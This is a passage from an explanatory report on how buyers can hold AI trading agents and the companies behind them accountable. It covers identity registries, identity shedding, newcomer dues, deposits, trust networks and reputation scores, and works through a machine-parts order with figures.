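For the buyer of machine parts, this could be enough for initial accountability if a court would obtain the supplier's name over missing parts, but the buyer can't be sure that it would. He et al. include breach of contract among the harms that call for tracing, yet they also warn that tracing powers might wrongly spread to civil disputes. A victim can't find the principal without a court, because the design deliberately prevents private parties from doing so.

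The paper appeared before the system's public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and contains no usage figures. Its authors work for organisations that built or run the system, and the lead author's company owns shares in the venture that operates it. Even so, they are frank about the system's drawbacks.

The most serious problem is that both bodies belong to one state, which can compel them both. Law and procedure restrain improper traces, but there is no technical barrier to them. Nobody can audit a complete trace, because that would require both halves of the link. The system also does not notify the person whose name the authority obtains. The paper concedes that abuse would be harder under a cryptographic scheme in which several parties must cooperate before anyone can compute the name.

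The system also weakens behaviour-based trust. A platform that bans a dishonest seller's agent cannot recognise the next one the seller registers, and a good reputation cannot carry over from one of a person's agents to another. The Center can block all of a person's agents through the shared number when an authorised agency formally requests it, but the paper does not specify how that person could appeal. People whose faces the scan fails to recognise cannot register agents, and the paper does not specify what recourse they have. These failures are more common in some demographic groups than in others.

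No Chinese law requires people to register their agents with the system, although a service may refuse to deal with an agent that lacks the credential. An operator who plans to cheat can therefore avoid registering, and the system protects only buyers who reject unregistered agents.

### Which objections defeat accountability

The definition of an accountable party helps sort these objections. A mistake, a hidden instruction or a badly organised team may ruin the order, but the supplier still has to explain the failure and pay for it. Objections of this kind show only that an accountable party can still be unreliable.

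A valid delegation chain does not give a buyer accountability if it ends at a front, an empty company or a party whose courts the buyer cannot reach. A stolen key also defeats accountability, unless the supplier agreed to answer for whatever its key signs or knew of the theft and kept quiet. When responsibility is divided, the buyer still has a contract claim, but an injured outsider may face several possible defendants without proof against any of them.

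The objections about issuers, privacy and exclusion concern the burden of proving that an accountable party exists. An honest newcomer may be unable to prove this, or may have good reasons not to, and a buyer who insists on a complete chain will then lose a supplier that would have delivered.

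## How to admit an agent that has no record

A buyer who meets an agent with no record can't tell whether it is new or whether its operator has abandoned an older name. Dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one is called identity shedding, or whitewashing. People did it online long before AI agents existed. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells a newspaper report about a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse. When that group also banished her, she joined another.

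As in the model by Gatta and colleagues, a seller profits from cheating whenever the one-off gain exceeds what it would lose by starting again under a new name. The seller would lose nothing if names were free and buyers treated newcomers as well as established sellers.

### Why honest newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick study this problem with a repeated game. In each round, each player meets a randomly chosen partner and either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each. If one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. After each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players. Everyone can see the history of every name, but any player can take a new name for free and pass as a newcomer.

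If names were permanent, players could keep one another honest by cheating anyone who had broken the rules in the previous round. When new names are free, an offender can escape this punishment by returning under a different one. The players could agree that a single act of cheating permanently ends all cooperation. That threat works in theory, but one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation across the whole market.

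A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers pay dues. Established players cooperate with one another, but in some rounds, which a public random draw selects, they cheat the newcomers they meet. Newcomers have to cooperate anyway. Suppose a tenth of the players leaves after each round. Cheating an established player gains 1 point now, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the cheat is still playing in the next round and has to return as a newcomer. When dues are payable, being a newcomer costs 2 points against an established partner and 1 point against another newcomer, or 1.9 points on average. If *q* is the probability that dues are payable, they deter cheating when

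0.9 × *q* × 1.9 ≥ 1

so *q* must be at least 0.585.

Honest newcomers face the same dues as returning cheats because nobody can tell them apart. This lowers the average payoff from 1 point a round to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do much better in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes. In the parts market, a supplier might pay its dues by selling its first ten $20,000 orders at a 10 per cent discount. The discounts would total $20,000, enough to cancel the gain from stealing $20,000 and starting afresh, but every honest entrant would give up the same amount.

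This model assumes that players do not know when they will leave. Dues would not deter a supplier that plans to close after the next order, because it would never face them.

A marketplace could charge an entry fee instead of letting its members mistreat newcomers. Somebody receives the fee, and nobody has to judge who misbehaved. But a fee that deters rich cheats may exclude poor honest traders. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, the same sum matters 100 times as much to a poor player as to a rich one. A fee large enough to deter the rich player from cheating would cost the poor one about eleven times what a career of honest trade is worth.

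### Identifiers that people can get only once

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is an identifier that each person can get only once for a given "arena", such as a marketplace. People may still use ordinary names, but others treat those names with suspicion. Others can trust a newcomer with a once-only identifier immediately, because anyone who cheats under it cannot get another. In the model, this removes the need for dues.

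The identifier doesn't have to reveal who holds it. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography by comparing it to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant seals a new public key inside and signs the outside with their real name. An intermediary checks that this is the person's first request and signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the key inside. The applicant can then show other traders an approved key that the intermediary has never seen.

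Proof of personhood is the current term for evidence that each account belongs to a different human. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each human principal at most one root credential and tying every agent to its principal. Websites already approximate this with identity documents, phone numbers and credit cards, but these methods are hard to scale.

A determined cheat can still borrow or buy other people's identities, or recruit someone to act as a front. An arena that covers only bearings lets a banned seller start again in office furniture, while one that covers the whole internet lets anyone connect a person's activities across every site. Companies are also a problem, because one person can register many of them.

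If the holder's name stays secret, a thief would permanently lose access to the marketplace, but the buyer wouldn't get its $20,000 back.

### Four ways in

A buyer can admit a newcomer without waiting for a universal system of once-only identifiers. The table compares four ways to admit the machine-parts supplier. It assumes the buyer would recover 80 per cent of its money through a claim against a known supplier.

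| Way in | What it supplies | Buyer's loss if the order fails | A way it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial order of $200 | Evidence about delivery | $200 | A thief repeats the trick under many names |
| Recommendation from a steel merchant, then a $20,000 order | A second party with something to lose | $20,000, unless the merchant guarantees the order | The thief pays the merchant to lie |
| Deposit of $5,000, then a $20,000 order | Compensation up to a fixed sum | $15,000 | Several buyers rely on the same deposit |
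| Chain to a known supplier, then a $20,000 order | A party that has to answer | $4,000 on average | The supplier is a front or has no money |

A trial limits each buyer's loss, but a thief with 100 free names can still steal 100 trial payments of $200 and collect the same $20,000. Trials also reduce trade with honest newcomers, when both sides would have gained from a larger order. Friedman and Resnick therefore find that starting with low stakes is less efficient than dues, which at least pass from the newcomer to somebody else. Each buyer would also prefer somebody else to run the trial, because later buyers get the evidence for free.

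How far a buyer can trust a recommendation depends on how much the recommender would lose if it proved false. Suppose the steel merchant expects $4,000 in future profit from the buyer. A thief who expects to steal $20,000 could pay the merchant $5,000 for a false recommendation and still keep $15,000. If the merchant hasn't guaranteed more orders than it can pay for, a written guarantee is much stronger, because the merchant then owes the buyer the stolen money.

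An established dealer could also take on the newcomer as a subcontractor. Tomašev and colleagues suggest putting "liability firebreaks" in long delegation chains. These are points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask its human principal for new authority. If the dealer accepts liability, the buyer can claim against the dealer, and the dealer can claim against the newcomer. This arrangement is only available to a newcomer that has contacts in the trade.

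Deposits help strangers without contacts, but somebody has to decide when to pay them out. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the supplier put up a deposit before starting work. The job counts as successful unless the buyer objects within a set period and puts up a matching bond. If automatic checks can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. A buyer who has just lost $20,000 would therefore need to find another $5,000 to claim the supplier's $5,000 deposit. If a bearing cracks after the period ends, the supplier will already have its deposit back.

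Insurance would spare the supplier from tying up its own money. But an insurer that knew only the beta formula's starting score of 0.5 would have to charge $10,000 to cover a $20,000 order. To set a sensible premium, it would have to investigate the supplier's owners, finances and premises, so admission would again depend on a known principal. Friedman and Resnick add that insurance creates moral hazard, meaning people take less care when somebody else bears the loss.

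A delegation chain to a known principal gives the buyer a claim against that principal beyond any deposit, but it provides no evidence that the agent can do the job.

### Starting trust for a fee

*AgentValve*, the October 2026 design for payments in AI markets, combines an entry fee with a form of vouching. It records how much money each agent trusts another with. A buyer can pay a seller only if enough trust connects them, directly or through intermediaries.

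A new seller can buy its first trust from one of the market's pre-approved TrustRoots. For example, if the seller pays a non-refundable $200 fee and the root's budget allows, the root trusts it with $200 without examining it individually. A new buyer can then place a $200 order through the root. The system reserves that $200 of trust until the buyer reports on the order, so that a second buyer can't rely on it.

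If the buyer reports success, the reservation ends and the buyer also trusts the seller directly with $200, so the seller can now take $400 at once. If the buyer reports failure, the reserved trust disappears. If the payment relied on an intermediary to connect the two parties, the buyer's trust in that intermediary shrinks too.

This makes extra identities useless unless somebody pays for them, since giving 100 new sellers $200 of trust each would require $20,000 in fees. In the paper's tests, adding 10,000 invented identities to a dishonest group did not increase the amount honest buyers could lose to it at any one moment.

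Losses over time can still exceed that amount. A seller could pay the $200 fee, fill one honest order and then steal $400. A seller could also benefit from a slow buyer, because the system restores the seller's trust if the buyer doesn't report before the deadline, even if the parts never came. The market may also destroy the fee instead of giving it to the victim.

The design also works poorly in a young market, where most agents are newcomers. *AgentValve* tested it on a network of 1,055 accounts derived from Ethereum payments, with test payments of at most about $12. Even under the most generous limits shown, only half of the payments went through. For 44 per cent of the payments, there wasn't enough trust between the two parties by any route. All the payments went through in a simulated network of 8,192 agents with more connections and more trust.

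### Records that follow the principal

*AgentValve* gives every agent its own trust record, even when one client owns several. A client whose agent has cheated can therefore register another with a clean record, although it must pay for new starting trust. A marketplace can prevent this by first identifying the agent's principal and then attaching the record to both the principal and the agent.

*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes this approach in MolTrust, a credential system that Kroehl's company runs. If an operator's agent breaks the rules and the operator registers a new agent, the violations carry over to the new one. MolTrust had only dozens of registered agents in June 2026, and Kroehl acknowledges that nobody has tested its defences against a serious attack. The approach works only if the principal's identity is harder to replace than the agent's.

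The agent's record helps to predict whether this software will ship the right parts, but it may need to start again when the supplier changes the model. The principal's record, which shows whether the supplier pays refunds and obeys arbitrators, remains useful after the change. A supplier with 1,000 agents will have some bad orders, so failures should count against the principal in proportion to its total trade. Good deliveries by an old agent are weaker evidence about a new one.

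Knowing the principals also makes endorsements easier to count. If the supplier secretly owns 50 agents that praise it, Reid and colleagues would have the reputation system ignore their praise. The marketplace should count praise from a real customer's 50 purchasing agents as one endorsement. When the marketplace doesn't know the principals, it has to look for suspicious patterns. MolTrust groups agents when the lists of parties that endorse them overlap by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. This could catch a ring of invented identities, but it might also group honest bearing suppliers that share most of their customers.

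Reid and colleagues warn that when language models summarise reports about an agent, they tend to give praise more weight than criticism. A marketplace therefore has to encourage negative reports. As of August 2026, they knew of no working reputation system that both encouraged negative reports and resisted fake identities.

*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), an Internet-Draft published in May, rates an agent's identity and conduct separately. It puts agents into three tiers by how well their identity has been verified, and it gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1 for its conduct. New agents start between 0.40 and 0.60. A well-identified agent that behaves badly can score 0.30, while a poorly identified one can score 0.85. Agents below the top tier may not make financial transactions, however good their score is.

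The score can include separate marks for provenance (where the agent comes from) and behavioural history. Hood advises against averaging them. With five marks, an agent that got 0.1 for provenance and 1 for everything else would average 0.82, which would hide that nobody knows who is behind it. Hood recommends that a low provenance mark dominate the total but doesn't provide a formula. A buyer could set a minimum for each mark.

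The top tier still doesn't guarantee an accountable party. An agent can qualify if its operator controls a web domain or if its registration appears in a public log, but the buyer can't learn from either fact which company would refund $20,000. The draft is an early proposal, and this version expired on 27 November 2026.

Once the buyer knows the principal, it can give the agent more freedom as evidence accumulates. Tomašev and colleagues call this graduated authority. Under their proposal, an agent with a good record might have standing permission for routine, easily reversed work, but would need new permission for each high-stakes task, sometimes from a human. If the agent's score suddenly dropped, the system would cancel its permissions and those of any agents it had delegated to. This would limit the damage from a faulty agent, but a competitor could trigger the cancellation with false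 complaints, so the marketplace should check that each complaint comes from a real customer.

### From a first order to a higher limit

Suppose the new supplier's agent has no record, but its delegation chain leads to a registered company that the marketplace has verified and its arbitrator can reach. The supplier places a $5,000 deposit, which the marketplace reserves for this buyer. After three successful orders, the buyer releases the deposit and raises the limit to $30,000.

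The buyer gains 10 per cent of the price when an order succeeds. If it fails, the buyer collects the deposit and expects to recover 80 per cent of the rest from the supplier. The buyer uses the beta formula, weighting earlier orders by their value relative to the new one.

| | First order | Second order | Third order | Later order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
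| Deposit | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | None |
| Score before the order | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Loss beyond the deposit | $0 | $5,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Loss still uncovered after a claim | $0 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Average value to the buyer | $250 | $200 | $180 | $160 |
| Average value without the chain | $250 | −$1,400 | −$4,180 | −$7,420 |

The chain lets the buyer place a $20,000 order after two deliveries. Such an order, with a $5,000 deposit, is worth placing once the buyer has seen $10,000 worth of successful deliveries. If the buyer had nobody to claim against, it would need to see about $130,000 worth.

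These figures leave out some losses. If missing parts would stop the production line at a cost of $30,000, even the first order would not be worth the risk, so the buyer should start with parts for its spare stock. It should also keep confidential drawings out of the early orders, because a deposit cannot undo a leak.

The limits should apply to all of the supplier's unfinished orders combined. If ten buyers each prepay $30,000 in the same week, the supplier holds $300,000 and may not have enough money to refund them all. In that case, a buyer that assumed it would recover 80 per cent could recover far less. Only the marketplace can see the total, so it has to enforce the limits.

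### A chain without a record, or a record without a chain

A buyer who needs $20,000 worth of parts immediately can't work up through smaller orders. Ordering from the newcomer with a delegation chain and a $5,000 deposit would lose the buyer $500 on average, because the newcomer's score is still 0.5. That is worse than the average gain of $680 from ordering from the anonymous agent with a score of 0.94, if that agent's past orders were comparable.

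The anonymous agent's advantage disappears if there is even a small chance that its record is fake. If a fake record means that the parts never arrive, the order is worth placing only if the probability of a fake is below about 3 per cent. Few buyers could be that confident on an open registry where one person can write hundreds of reviews for a few cents each. If the record is real but consists of $200 orders, the agent's weighted score is only 0.59 and the order is worth about −$7,000.

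The case for relying on the newcomer's chain depends on a different assumption. The third order in the table is worth placing only if the buyer would recover at least 77 per cent of the money that the deposit doesn't cover. The buyer would not recover that much from a supplier with few assets, or from one in a country where the buyer can't afford to sue.

If the buyer prefers the anonymous agent, it can ask that agent for a deposit too. With a $5,000 deposit, the order is worth $980 on average if the record is real, and the buyer can tolerate a 6 per cent chance that the record is fake. A deposit of the full $20,000 would protect the buyer's payment even if the whole record were invented.
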